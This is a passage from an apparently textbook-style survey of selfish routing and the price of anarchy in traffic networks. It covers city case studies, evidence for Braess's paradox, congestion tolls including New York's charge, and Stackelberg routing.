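Estimating the loss requires a map of the network, the number of trips between each origin and destination, and a travel-time curve for each road. A computer can then find the equilibrium by minimizing Beckmann's function and the optimum by minimizing total travel time.

Road lengths and lane counts are easy to look up, but demand is harder to measure. A traffic counter records how many cars pass but not where they are going, and many different sets of trips can produce the same counts. Researchers therefore infer the trips from household surveys, phone records or the counts themselves. They also rarely know how travel time rises with traffic on each road, so many use the Bureau of Public Roads curve with standard parameters. The choice of parameters matters, because the highest possible price of anarchy rises from 2.15 to 3.51 if the power in the curve is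 10 instead of 4. Most studies also assume that drivers are in equilibrium.

### Boston, London and New York

Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, mapped the main roads of three cities with Google Maps. For Boston they assumed a speed limit of 35 miles per hour everywhere and a capacity of 2,000 vehicles per hour for each lane. They used the engineers' curve with a power of 10, taken from a fit to traffic data. They sent varying amounts of traffic between two points in each city, with no other cars on the roads, and did not estimate how many people travel where.

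| City | Junctions | Road links | Trip | Highest price of anarchy | Single closures that would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 88 | 246 | Harvard Square to Boston Common | 1.30 | 6 |
| London | 82 | 217 | Borough to Farringdon | 1.24 | 7 |
| New York | 125 | 319 | Washington Market Park to Queens Midtown Tunnel | 1.28 | 12 |

At a ratio of 1.30, perfect routing would cut travel time by 23%. Boston reaches this ratio at 10,000 vehicles per hour, which Youn and colleagues consider realistic. But that flow would fill five lanes with drivers all making the same trip, whereas real streets carry many different trips at once. The figures are therefore better evidence of the possible loss on these street layouts than of drivers' actual loss.

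In all three cities, the ratio approaches 1 in very light and very heavy traffic, as the theory predicts, and fluctuates in between. O'Hare, Connors and Watling (2016), in *Mechanisms that Govern how the Price of Anarchy varies with Travel Demand*, trace the fluctuations to changes in the set of routes in use. As traffic grows, a planner starts using a new route before selfish drivers do. If every road follows the engineers' curve with the same power d, the planner starts at (d + 1)^(−1/d) times the demand at which the drivers start. This fraction is 1/2 in Pigou's example, where d = 1, and about 67% when d = 4. When the planner adds a route, the ratio becomes higher than it would have been without that route. When the drivers add it too, the ratio starts to climb more slowly or to fall. The effects reverse when a route drops out of use.

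O'Hare and colleagues tested this on a standard model of Sioux Falls with 24 junctions and 76 links. Using 528 pairs of origins and destinations, they found 364 levels of demand at which some set of best routes changed. In their simpler tests, once the best routes stopped changing, the gap between the price of anarchy and 1 shrank roughly as 1/M⁸, where M is total demand and d = 4. Doubling the traffic would then divide the gap by about 256. A city's price of anarchy therefore means little unless the level of traffic is also given.

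### Speed records from eastern Massachusetts

In *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016) used far more data. Boston's regional planning organization gave them road capacities and the average speed on more than 13,000 road segments for every minute of 2012. They converted speeds into flows with a simple traffic model and estimated the trips that could have produced those flows. They then searched for the travel-time curve that brought the observed flows closest to an equilibrium, and adjusted the estimated trips to fit. The method assumes drivers were in equilibrium, so it cannot test whether they were.

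The average ratio for evening traffic in April 2012 was about 1.5 on each of three highway networks, which had 8, 22 and 74 junctions. If that is right, perfect routing would save a third of all travel time. On the network with 22 junctions, the daily ratio ranged from nearly 1 to more than 2.2 and had no obvious correlation with the ratio on the largest network, which contains the smaller one. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of correlation to the extra routes in the larger network, but noise could also explain it.

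The results for one Sunday also suggest a problem with the estimates. Almost no road in the largest network was congested that evening, yet the model predicts lower costs in most areas under optimal routing. Since a planner can save almost nothing in light traffic, any sizeable saving would have to come from a mismatch between the observed flows, which determine the numerator of the ratio, and the estimated trips, which determine the denominator. The first estimate of the trips also assumes uncongested roads, so it is least accurate at rush hour. The average of 1.5 is therefore weaker evidence than the amount of data suggests.

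*Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025), a more recent case study, models 14,178 trips on a simplified network of Zurich with 188 junctions and 525 links. Even without tolls, the price of anarchy depends on how far the losses of different groups of travellers can be compared. If a minute matters more to some groups than to others, a city has no single price of anarchy until someone decides how much weight to give each group's time. Many models treat everyone alike, which avoids the question. For example, *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026), a study of six US cities, values all travel time at $0.30 a minute.

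### Journeys to school in Singapore

*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) uses recorded journeys instead of a model of the road network. It analyses the morning journeys of 15,875 students in Singapore who carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds. It divides the recorded travel times by the times that Google's route planner gave for the same trips in light traffic. This ratio is an upper limit on the price of anarchy, because even optimal routing cannot make trips faster than they would be on empty roads.

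The ratio was 1.34 for all students, 1.18 for the 57% who used public transport, and 1.86 for those who travelled by car. The relevant limit for roads is 1.86, which is not much below the theoretical maximum of 2.15. The average car journey took about 22 minutes and would have taken just under 12 in light traffic, but these data cannot show how many of the 10 extra minutes better routing would have saved. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), an earlier version of the study, estimated the ratio at between 1.11 and 1.22, so the result is sensitive to the details of the calculation.

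### Do drivers take the fastest route?

Among the Singapore students who always used the same mode of transport, 94% also took the same route every day. We would expect this in an equilibrium, but also from habit.

To tell these apart, Monnot and colleagues compared students who lived within about 400 metres of each other and left for the same school, by the same mode, within 20 minutes of each other. In equilibrium, their journeys should take about the same time. Among students who were not the fastest in their group, the median gap to the fastest was 4 minutes 40 seconds and the mean gap was 6 minutes. The average journey took about 29 minutes.

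These gaps may overstate the students' mistakes, because even if everyone in a group takes the same route, one of them will be fastest through luck at traffic lights. The gaps may also understate the mistakes, because the comparison misses any faster route that nobody in the group used. In 113 of 230 groups that appeared on at least two days, the same student was always the fastest. This is weak evidence of a stable pattern, because the groups averaged fewer than three students, and with two students and two days, the same student would be fastest both times half the time by chance alone.

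In *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing*, Benita, Bilò and colleagues (2020) reconstructed 449 of the car journeys on a road map. On empty roads, the median chosen route would take 45% longer than the fastest one, and a quarter of the routes would take at least 88% longer. Some of these detours may make sense in traffic, and some may be errors in the reconstruction.

Still, nearly 80% of the chosen routes would take less than twice as long as the fastest route on empty roads. Pigou's two roads differ by far more, because one of them takes no time when empty. Benita and colleagues prove that if drivers only consider routes within a factor of two, the price of anarchy for cost functions of degree 4 is at most 1.70 instead of 2.15. If the routes also share no junctions, the limit is 1.37. With this restriction on routes, two parallel roads are no longer the worst case, so the shape of the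 network matters. The limit of 1.70 does not strictly apply to Singapore, because about a fifth of the journeys used routes outside the factor of two.

Laboratory experiments give more direct evidence of what people try to do. O'Hare and colleagues cite route-choice experiments by Selten and co-authors (2007) and tests of Braess's paradox by Rapoport and co-authors (2009), in which people tended to choose the routes that minimized their own travel costs. This supports the assumption that drivers are selfish, but drivers in a city have many more routes to choose from and may not know how long each one takes.

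Drivers can also lose time out of habit. *The impact of digital navigation on travel behaviour* describes a study that used data from the navigation app Waze to model traffic during the 2016 Olympics in Rio de Janeiro. In the model, journeys took up to 7% longer when drivers kept to their usual routes than when everyone took either their own fastest route or the best route for travellers as a whole. Where habit is strong, helping drivers find their own fastest routes may save time.

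### Selfish routing and total delay

Most of the delay in a traffic jam would remain even if a planner chose everyone's route. Çolak, Lima and González (2016), in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, estimated how much of the delay comes from selfish routing in Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area, Rio de Janeiro, Lisbon and Porto. They worked out where people live and work from billions of mobile phone records, converted this into morning rush-hour car trips, and assigned the trips to roads from OpenStreetMap. On average, selfish routing caused only 15–30% of the minutes lost to congestion. It delayed the average commuter by 2.1 minutes in Lisbon and 2.6 in Rio.

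Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes on empty roads and 30 in traffic. If selfish routing causes 15–30% of the 10-minute delay, the trip would take 27 to 28.5 minutes under optimal routing. The price of anarchy is then between 1.05 and 1.11, although the trip takes 1.5 times as long as on empty roads. If traffic lengthened the trip to 40 minutes instead, the same percentages would give a price of anarchy between 1.08 and 1.18.

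The remaining delay comes from too many cars on too little road. In the five cities, congestion rose with the ratio of the distance drivers wanted to travel to the distance the roads could carry. A low price of anarchy therefore doesn't mean that traffic is flowing well.

Çolak and colleagues compared their travel times with those of an online map provider for the 2,000 busiest origin-destination pairs, and theirs were too long overall. They suggest that real drivers may be somewhere between the equilibrium and the optimum. Errors in the estimated demand could also have made the travel times too long. Either way, the estimates of minutes lost may be too high.

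### Does closing a road speed up traffic?

In calculations for Boston, London and New York, Youn and colleagues closed each road in turn and found 25 closures that would shorten the average trip, between 2% and 4% of the roads in each city. These predictions apply to one trip at one level of traffic, and a different trip could produce a different list. A road that delays people going to Boston Common may be useful to people going elsewhere.

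Three cities are often cited as real examples of Braess's paradox. Traffic reportedly improved when Seoul removed an elevated motorway, when New York closed 42nd Street for a day in 1990, and when Stuttgart closed a central street. *TraSculptor* (2025), a paper on software for road planners, repeats all three stories and refers readers to Wikipedia. Youn and colleagues call the evidence for older anecdotes "sketchy" and cite, among others, a newspaper article about 42nd Street.

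The Stuttgart story has the clearest origin. According to *Hierarchical Traffic Networks* (Moreira and Zverovich, 2026), Murchland described in 1970 how major road investments in the city centre failed to bring the expected improvement until the city closed a cross-street. This is consistent with the paradox, but closing a cross-street also removes traffic that holds up the main road at a junction, which could shorten journeys even if nobody changed route.

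Faster traffic after a closure does not by itself prove the paradox. Some people may have stayed at home, taken a train or travelled at another time, and fewer cars would mean less delay on almost any network. A convincing test would compare both travel times and the number of trips before and after the closure, and the closure would have to last longer than a day so that drivers had time to settle into new routes.

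Moreira and Zverovich studied how likely the paradox is in Braess's five-link network when the roads belong to different classes, from motorways down to local streets. With each step down in class, the travel time on an empty road is multiplied by k and the extra delay per car by l, where both are greater than 1. They proved that the paradox cannot occur if k = l. If k = 1.1 and each link's class is chosen at random from ten, the probability of the paradox is at most 1.1% for any l and any amount of traffic. Their simulations with other random values also gave mostly very low probabilities.

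These results concern a single small network, but a city contains many combinations of roads that could produce Braess's paradox. Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that in one model of large random networks, there is almost always some level of traffic and some set of roads whose closure would shorten trips by a constant factor. So the paradox may be rare at any given place and still occur somewhere in most cities. None of these calculations shows that closing a particular road actually shortened trips.

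### What the static model leaves out

The ratios computed above all describe steady traffic flow. *Braess' Paradox in Uniform Affine Grid Networks* (2026) acknowledges that real traffic varies and may never reach an equilibrium, but still assumes that it does because the paradox is defined as a comparison between equilibria. *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles* (2026) also assumes that travellers know every available route.

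The model assumes steady flow, so queues never grow. In the engineers' curve, a road can carry more than its capacity indefinitely, only more slowly. On a real road, the surplus cars queue, and once the queue reaches the previous junction, it also blocks drivers going elsewhere. The model ignores their delay because each road's travel time depends only on its own traffic. It may therefore understate the harm from joining a busy road.

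The static model also fixes when people travel. Suppose 3,000 drivers need to cross a bridge that lets 50 cars through per minute. If they all reach it at 8:00, the last driver waits an hour and the average wait is half an hour. If they arrived at a steady 50 per minute from 8:00 to 9:00, each could cross at the same moment as before without waiting. There is only one route, so the static price of anarchy is 1, even though better timing would remove the queue.

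## Can tolls bring selfish routing to the optimum?

In a nonatomic game, the right tolls make selfish drivers minimize total travel time. With finitely many players, the same tolls make the optimum an equilibrium but can also create equilibria worse than any that existed without them. New York's toll, introduced in January 2025, is much cruder than the tolls in either theory because it is a flat fee to enter one part of the city.

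### The marginal-cost toll

The marginal-cost toll charges each driver for the delay they cause others, which is x·c′(x) on a road with load x, measured for now in hours. The driver then bears a cost of

c(x) + x·c′(x),

which is the slope of x·c(x), the road's total travel time.

When every road has such a toll, the cost in Beckmann's function changes from c(t) to c(t) + t·c′(t). The integral of this new cost from 0 to x is x·c(x), so the function becomes the total travel time Σ x·c(x). The equilibria are the outcomes that minimize it, so they are optimal. The proof requires x·c(x) to be convex on every road, which holds for the engineers' curve and for all polynomials with non-negative coefficients.

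In Pigou's example, one road always takes 1 hour and the other takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it. The optimum puts half the drivers on each road, so the second road takes half an hour. A toll on the second road equivalent to another half hour makes the two roads equally attractive, so nobody wants to switch.

No driver gains from the toll directly. Half of them still spend an hour on the road, and the others spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour. The average travel time falls from 1 hour to ¾ of an hour, but the whole saving is collected as toll revenue, so the toll helps people only if the city returns the money or spends it on something useful. In Braess's network, the tolls that restore the optimum leave each driver with 1½ hours of driving and a toll worth half an hour, which together are no better than the original 2 hours of driving. Closing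 the free link would also reduce the drive to 1½ hours, without a toll.

Marginal-cost tolls can be high. On a road that takes a + b·x^d minutes at traffic flow x, the toll is d·b·x^d minutes, or d times the delay caused by traffic. With the usual d = 4, a road where traffic adds 5 minutes in the optimum needs a toll worth 20 minutes. If drivers value their time at 30 cents a minute, the toll is $6.

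### Unknown demand and untolled roads

A toll can vary with the load or stay fixed at the level it would have at the optimum. Either kind makes the optimum an equilibrium, but a planner who sets a fixed toll generally has to know how many people want to travel.

There is a way around this if all roads follow the engineers' curve with the same power d. The total travel time is then d + 1 times Beckmann's function for roads that take a/(d + 1) + b·x^d. If the city refunds each driver d/(d + 1) of the time a road takes when empty, drivers choose the optimal routes at every level of demand. On Pigou's roads, this means refunding half an hour to drivers on the fixed-time road, which has the same effect as charging half an hour on the other. With a power of 4, the refund would be 80% of the empty-road time. However, the argument assumes that the number of trips stays the same, and paying people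 to drive long distances would probably increase driving.

Tolls on only some roads can make trips longer. Suppose one unit of traffic chooses between two roads, each of which takes x hours to travel when it carries x units of traffic. Without tolls, traffic splits evenly and each trip takes 30 minutes, which is optimal. Marginal-cost tolls on both roads would leave this split unchanged. If only one road has its toll, equivalent to half an hour of travel time, three quarters of the drivers take the other road, and the average trip takes 37½ minutes.

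### Drivers who value time differently

Some drivers will pay more than others to save an hour. Suppose that on Pigou's roads 20% of drivers value an hour at $30 and the rest at $10. The average is $14, so a planner who treats everyone as average would set the toll at $7, the average value of half an hour. That toll deters most of the $10 drivers, so only 30% of all drivers use the congestible road, and the total travel time is 0.79 instead of the optimal 0.75. A toll of $5 would produce the optimum, because the $30 drivers would all pay it and the $10 drivers would be indifferent between the roads when half of all drivers use the congestible one.

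Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2002), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, proved that suitable tolls exist for any such mixture of drivers, provided they all share one origin and one destination. Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian (2004), in *Tolls for heterogeneous selfish users in multicommodity networks and generalized congestion games*, extended this to any number of origins and destinations. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos did so independently in the same year.

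We can find the tolls by linear programming. We fix each road's travel time at its value in the optimum and give the road as many places as its optimal load. We then assign drivers to routes to minimize the total money value of their travel time. The linear program gives a price for a place on each road, and at those prices each driver's assigned route is the cheapest for that driver. If travel times strictly increase with load, the assignment must fill every place, because otherwise its total travel time would be lower than the optimum's. Charging the prices as tolls therefore makes the optimal loads an equilibrium. On Pigou's roads, one more place on the congestible road would save half an hour for a driver who values time at $10 an hour, so the toll is $5.

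These tolls minimize the total hours people spend on the road, not the monetary value of those hours. The people who pay for the faster road are those whose time is most valuable, or who simply have the most money. The theorem does not settle whether the city should count everyone's hours equally.

### Travellers who may stay at home

A toll can be useful even with only one road if people can decide not to travel. Suppose one unit of people could use a road that takes x hours when x of them drive. The trip's value to them is spread evenly from 0 to 1 hour of driving. Without a toll, half of them drive, and each trip takes half an hour. The trips are worth 3/8 in total and take 2/8, for a net benefit of 1/8.

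In the optimum only a third of them drive, each trip takes 20 minutes, and the net benefit rises to 1/6. A marginal-cost toll worth 20 minutes achieves this, because the time and toll together are then equivalent to 40 minutes, and exactly a third of the people value the trip at least that much. The refund scheme would achieve nothing here, because the road takes no time when empty.

When people choose only whether to drive, a single cutoff separates those who drive from those who don't. One cutoff isn't enough if they also choose among destinations, since someone may care a lot about one destination and little about another. In *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026) handle this case with optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the best way to match one distribution to another. They use it to match travellers to destinations, one of which can be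 staying at home. For any given loads, the best matching comes with a price for each destination, and each traveller goes where their value exceeds the price by the most.

In one example, 9 units of travellers choose between two destinations, each worth between 0 and 3 to them. The roads to the first and second destinations take 6x + 33 and 4x, where x is the number of units using the road. Without tolls, 0.5 units go to the first destination and 8.5 to the second. Marginal-cost tolls of 12 and 28 change the split to 2 and 7, which is optimal. Total travel time falls from 307 to 286, and the total value travellers get from their destinations rises from 14.7 to 16.8.

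Su and colleagues prove that marginal-cost tolls make the optimum an equilibrium whenever x·c(x) is convex for every facility. A facility that has reached a strict capacity limit needs an extra charge. The theorem assumes that travellers differ in what a trip is worth to them but all mind an hour of delay equally, so it complements the results on different values of time but does not cover them.

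### Why tolls can backfire with finitely many players

In an atomic game, a player on a facility with load x delays x − 1 others. The marginal-cost toll is therefore (x − 1)·[c(x) − c(x − 1)], and time and toll together come to

x·c(x) − (x − 1)·c(x − 1).

When we add these costs from load 1 up to the current load x, everything cancels except x·c(x). Rosenthal's potential for the game with tolls is therefore the social cost. The optimum minimizes it, so the optimum is an equilibrium and the price of stability is 1.

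However, other equilibria may exist, because an outcome can be stable even if two players could lower the social cost by switching together. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) gives a two-driver example in which marginal-cost tolls raise the cost of the worst equilibrium from 2 to 6. The following game has the same total costs. Every road takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Each driver can take a short route of one road, or a long route of two private lanes and the other driver's short road.

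If both drivers take their short routes, each trip takes 1 minute. If both take their long routes, each trip takes 3 minutes. Without tolls, they would not stay on the long routes, because a driver who switched to the short route would share it with the other driver and take only 2 minutes. With tolls, that driver would also pay the equivalent of 1 minute for delaying the other, so switching saves nothing. The toll is correct for a driver who switches alone, but if both switched, neither would delay the other.

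With affine costs the loss can't be any larger than in this example. Let x be a facility's load in an equilibrium with tolls and y its load in the optimum. Each user of the facility bears a cost of a(2x − 1) + b, and a newcomer would bear a(2x + 1) + b. No player gains by switching to their optimal strategy, so

Σ x[a(2x − 1) + b] ≤ Σ y[a(2x + 1) + b], summed over every facility.

Rearranging gives

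C(x) ≤ Σ [a(x − x² + 2xy + y) + by].

The expression in round brackets is at most 3y², because 3y² exceeds it by (x − y)(x − y − 1) + 2y(y − 1), and neither term is negative when x and y are whole numbers. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most 3 times the optimal cost, compared with 2.5 times without tolls.

This is a variant of the smoothness argument. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) explains that the original version isn't precise enough here because players count tolls as a cost and the planner doesn't. The paper's version adds up what players would lose or gain by switching, tolls included, and compares the total with the social cost, which excludes tolls.

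### Better tolls for atomic games

Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos showed in 2010 that with affine costs, a fixed toll on each facility can lower the price of anarchy from 5/2 to 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.15. The toll is about 0.87a, slightly less than the delay a that one user causes another. In the three-player game that reaches 5/2 without tolls, each bad strategy uses three facilities and each good one uses two, so a flat charge per facility makes players leave the bad equilibrium.

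This toll is local, meaning it depends only on the facility's own cost function and load. A global toll may also depend on the rest of the game, such as who can use which facility. Paccagnan and colleagues computed the best local tolls by linear programming. The table gives the worst price of anarchy under each kind of toll.

| Highest power of load in the costs | No toll | Marginal-cost toll | Best fixed local toll | Best local toll that varies with load | Global toll |
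|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.15 | 2.012 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.58 | 13.00 | 5.33 | 5.10 | 5 |
| 3 | 41.54 | 57.36 | 18.36 | 15.55 | 15 |
| 4 | 267.64 | 391.00 | 89.41 | 55.45 | 52 |

Local tolls cannot remove every bad equilibrium, because identical facilities must have the same toll rule. Suppose there are three servers, and each user's job takes as many minutes as its server has users. Ben can use only server 1, Ann can use 1 or 2, and Cal can use 2 or 3. If Ann joins Ben on server 1 and Cal takes server 2, their times total 5 minutes, compared with 3 if each had a server to themselves. Ann would still share a server if she moved, and Cal would still be alone if he moved, so any local toll would charge them the same as before and neither has a reason to move. In larger games of this kind, the ratio of equilibrium to optimal total time reaches about 2.012, so no local toll can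 guarantee a lower ratio. A planner who knew the players' options could spread everyone out by putting a small charge on server 2 and a slightly larger one on server 1.

Tolls that improve the worst equilibrium can make the best one worse. In *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2021) proved that the local tolls with the lowest price of anarchy have an equal price of stability. For affine costs both are 2.012, whereas the price of stability without tolls is 1.577. Marginal-cost tolls are the only local tolls with a price of stability of 1, but their price of anarchy is 3. A planner might therefore prefer marginal-cost tolls if they can recommend an equilibrium, but should otherwise avoid them. For affine and quadratic costs, some local tolls give better values of both ratios than having no tolls.

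More is possible if the planner knows the whole game and needs only one good equilibrium. In *Cost-Balancing Tolls for Atomic Network Congestion Games*, Fotakis and Spirakis (2010) showed how to compute tolls that make any chosen outcome an equilibrium when all players travel between the same two points. But *On the Existence of Optimal Taxes for Network Congestion Games* proves that if players differ in how much they mind paying, it may be impossible to make every equilibrium optimal, even for parallel links with linear costs.

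### Tolls and the best efficient algorithm

The global tolls in the table use much more information than local ones but lower the ratio only slightly. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (Paccagnan and Gairing, 2021) proves that no efficient method can guarantee a lower ratio unless P = NP, even if the planner can assign every player's strategy directly.

Their limit for a cost function c is the largest value, over all whole numbers x ≥ 1, of

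E[P·c(P)] / (x·c(x)),

where P is a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean x. The denominator is a facility's total cost when exactly x players use it. The numerator is its expected total cost when players arrive independently at random and x of them come on average. For c(x) = x, the ratio is (x² + x)/x² = 1 + 1/x, which is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2.

The random arrivals come from the games in the hardness proof. In some of these games, an assignment exists that puts exactly x players on every facility, while in others no assignment does much better than a random one. It is NP-hard to tell the two kinds apart, so it is also NP-hard to guarantee an outcome closer to the optimum than this ratio.

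Paccagnan and Gairing design tolls that reach the limit by letting players split themselves among strategies and replacing each facility's total cost with its expected cost under random arrivals. A computer can efficiently solve the resulting convex problem, and the solution determines tolls that vary with load. Every equilibrium then has a total cost of at most the limiting ratio times the optimum, plus an arbitrarily small error. The same bound applies to players who use no-regret learning. A computer can therefore simulate such players, keep the best outcome they reach, and match the guarantee of the best possible efficient algorithm.

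The limit of 2 is consistent with the price of stability of 1.577. An equilibrium with cost at most 1.577 times the optimum always exists, but no efficient algorithm can find one in every game unless P = NP.

For roads, the limit is much closer to 1. With costs ax + b, it is 1 + q, where q is the largest value of a/(a + b) on any facility. If one car adds at most a thousandth to the travel time on an empty road, the limit is 1.001. Marginal-cost tolls also become optimal as the number of players on a fixed network grows and each player's effect on the loads shrinks to zero.

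### New York's toll

New York's congestion charge is simpler than a marginal-cost toll, which would vary from road to road and with the traffic. Most cars pay $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays or 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekends, and 75% less at other times. Drivers who have paid can drive around the zone all day at no further charge. Taxis and ride-hail cars instead pay a small fee for each trip. The charge does not apply to two highways along the edge of the zone or to roads outside it.

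The toll's effect on those other roads was hard to predict. Some drivers might go around the zone and slow traffic on the roads they moved to, as in the example with two roads. Others might stop driving to Manhattan, which would speed up traffic on the roads that lead there. In a survey before the toll began, 90% of economists agreed that it would substantially reduce congestion in the zone, but most were unsure whether traffic just outside would increase.

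In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) used anonymized Google Maps trips to measure speeds on individual road segments. They estimated what speeds would have been without the toll using a generalized synthetic control, which predicts New York's speeds from those in other large US cities, based on how they moved together before January 2025. Average speeds inside the zone were 11% higher than predicted. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, perhaps because some people started driving again once they noticed the roads were faster.

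Speeds outside the zone also rose, with little sign of slowdowns. The gain averaged 6.4% on roads where at least 80% of drivers were going to or from the zone, and 1–1.5% on highways and main roads where fewer than 20% were. The comparison with other cities cannot by itself rule out another change that happened only in New York at the same time. But a change that affected the whole city would not obviously raise speeds more on roads with more zone traffic, so this pattern is good evidence that the toll was the cause.

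| Trip | Rise in average speed |
|---|---|
| To the zone | 3.7% |
| Within the zone | 4% |
| From the zone | 6.2% |
| Entirely outside the zone | 0.4–1.9% |

Even the smallest of these gains matter, because untolled trips far outnumber tolled ones. If 300,000 tolled trips each save 3 minutes and 15 million untolled trips each save 10 seconds, the tolled trips save 900,000 minutes in total and the untolled trips save 2.5 million. Cook and colleagues find that the small savings on untolled trips account for most of the toll's total effect on drivers' welfare. They attribute the size of the gains to steep congestion curves. For example, if traffic accounts for half of the travel time on a road that follows the engineers' curve, reducing the number of cars by 1% cuts the travel time by about 2%.

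Official figures give a less tidy picture, according to SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an analysis of public traffic data.

| Measure | Result | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering the zone, first year | 11% fewer | Camera counts with a baseline from earlier years |
| Weekday entries, March to mid-September 2026 | 3.4% fewer | The same cameras a year earlier |
| State figures for speed in the zone, 2025 | 4% higher | Before and after the toll |
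| City figures for yellow taxi speed | 6.5 mph, the lowest on record | Yellow taxis only, over time |

The state's 4% compares speeds before and after the toll, so it includes the effects of everything else that changed. The 11% from Google Maps uses a synthetic control to try to remove those effects. If both figures covered the same vehicles and hours, together they would imply that speeds would have fallen by about 6% without the toll. They don't, so this reconciles them only roughly. The taxi figure covers a single fleet and, like the state's, involves no comparison with a city without a toll.

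Entry counts also don't measure congestion, because they don't show how far vehicles drive inside the zone or how long they stay. Ride-hail cars, for example, can circulate there for hours. Vehicle entries into this part of Manhattan have fallen by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis became slower during the 2010s. The 11% fall in entries and the 11% rise in speeds match only by coincidence.

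Estimating New York's price of anarchy would require comparing the equilibrium without tolls with the best possible routing of the same trips, and none of these figures comes from that comparison. The toll also works partly by discouraging trips, whereas the standard price of anarchy keeps their number fixed. On the single road where people could stay at home, the toll cuts travel time from 30 minutes to 20, raising speeds by 50%, but the price of anarchy on that road is 1 when the number of trips is fixed.

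## What can a planner do without tolls?

A planner who cannot charge tolls can choose routes for some of the traffic, close roads, or slow traffic on some roads. Each method restores the optimum in some small networks, but the guarantees for general networks are much weaker.

### Directing part of the traffic

In Stackelberg routing, a leader chooses routes for a fraction α of the traffic, and everyone else then chooses selfishly. The leader might be an internet provider that controls part of the traffic on its network. Roughgarden proposed a rule called largest latency first. The leader computes the optimal loads for all the traffic and ranks the routes by their travel times under those loads. It then fills each route to its optimal load, starting with the slowest, until the traffic it controls runs out.

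On Pigou's roads, the optimum puts half the drivers on each road. A leader who controls half the traffic sends all of it along the fixed-time road, and the selfish drivers all take the congestible road, so the outcome is optimal. If the leader sent its half along the congestible road instead, the selfish drivers would still take that road, and every trip would take an hour, as it does without a leader. The rule works because it directs drivers only to roads that selfish drivers underuse. But the directed drivers travel for twice as long as the others, so the leader needs drivers who will follow its directions anyway.

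On parallel roads, the rule keeps total travel time to at most 1/α times the optimum, whatever the cost functions. To see why, let T be the travel time, in the optimal assignment, on the fastest road the leader uses. The places in that assignment that the leader leaves free can hold all the selfish drivers, and they are on roads that take at most T. An equilibrium on parallel roads makes the longest selfish trip as short as possible, so no selfish driver takes longer than T.

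The directed drivers take no longer than they would on the same roads in the optimum. A road they share with selfish drivers takes at most T, and a road they have to themselves carries no more traffic than in the optimum. Let A be the directed drivers' total time in the optimum, which is at least αT. The selfish drivers take at most (1 − α)T in total, which is at most (1 − α)A/α. The directed drivers add at most A, so all drivers together take at most A/α. Since A is no more than the optimal total for everyone, their total is at most 1/α times the optimum.

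The table gives the highest possible ratio of total travel time to the optimum. The last column is for a simpler rule, in which the leader sends a fraction α of the optimal traffic along every route.

| Share directed | Parallel roads, any costs | Parallel roads, affine costs | Any network, affine costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.14 | 1.21 |
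| 75% | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1.13 |

In Braess's network, every selfish driver takes the free link whatever the leader does, so only a leader who controls all the traffic can restore the optimum. A leader who controls half the traffic cannot bring the ratio in this network below 1.08 with any rule.

Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010) proved in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* that, for general networks and arbitrary costs, no rule has a guarantee that depends only on α. Suppose the leader controls half the traffic. A quarter of all drivers are long-distance drivers who must cross k stretches of main road. The other three quarters form k equal local groups, one for each stretch. Local drivers can take either their group's stretch or a side road that always takes an hour. A stretch takes no time when it carries only the long-distance drivers, and its travel time rises linearly to one hour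 as the whole local group joins them.

The main road is never slower than the side road, so selfish local drivers take it. The leader controls only enough traffic to send two thirds of the local drivers along the side roads. The k stretches therefore take at least k/3 hours in total, and the long-distance drivers, a quarter of the traffic, add at least k/12 hours to the social cost. If all local drivers used the side roads, the social cost would be ¾ of an hour. The ratio is therefore at least k/9, which grows without limit as the main road gets longer.

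Bonifaci and colleagues extended the result to networks with one origin and one destination. They also point out that it applies to altruists, meaning drivers who choose routes for the common good. Altruists can do no more than a leader could, so they cannot guarantee a bounded loss while a fixed share of drivers remains selfish.

The loss can be arbitrarily large only in large networks. If the leader directs a fraction α of the drivers in a network with one origin, one destination, n junctions and m roads, largest latency first keeps total travel time within (n − 1)(m + 1/α) times the optimum. Without a leader, total travel time under selfish routing is at most that of the optimal routing of twice the traffic. A leader lowers this factor of 2 to 1 + √(1 − α), which is 1.5 if the leader directs three quarters of the drivers.

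### Choosing which roads to close

Closing the free link in Braess's network shortens every trip. In a larger network, a planner would like to find the closures that shorten trips the most. If each road's travel time is an affine function of its traffic and all drivers share one origin and destination, trips with every road open are at most 4/3 as long as they would be under the best closures. Roughgarden (2006) proved in *On the severity of Braess's Paradox* that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor below 4/3 unless P = NP.

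The lecture slides *Improving Selfish Routing* (2020) outline the proof. It starts from the hard problem of deciding whether a network of one-way streets has a path from s₁ to t₁ and another from s₂ to t₂ that share no junction. We set the travel time on all these streets to zero, then add an origin with roads to s₁ and s₂ and a destination with roads from t₁ and t₂. The new roads at s₁ and t₂ take x hours at load x, and those at s₂ and t₁ always take 1 hour.

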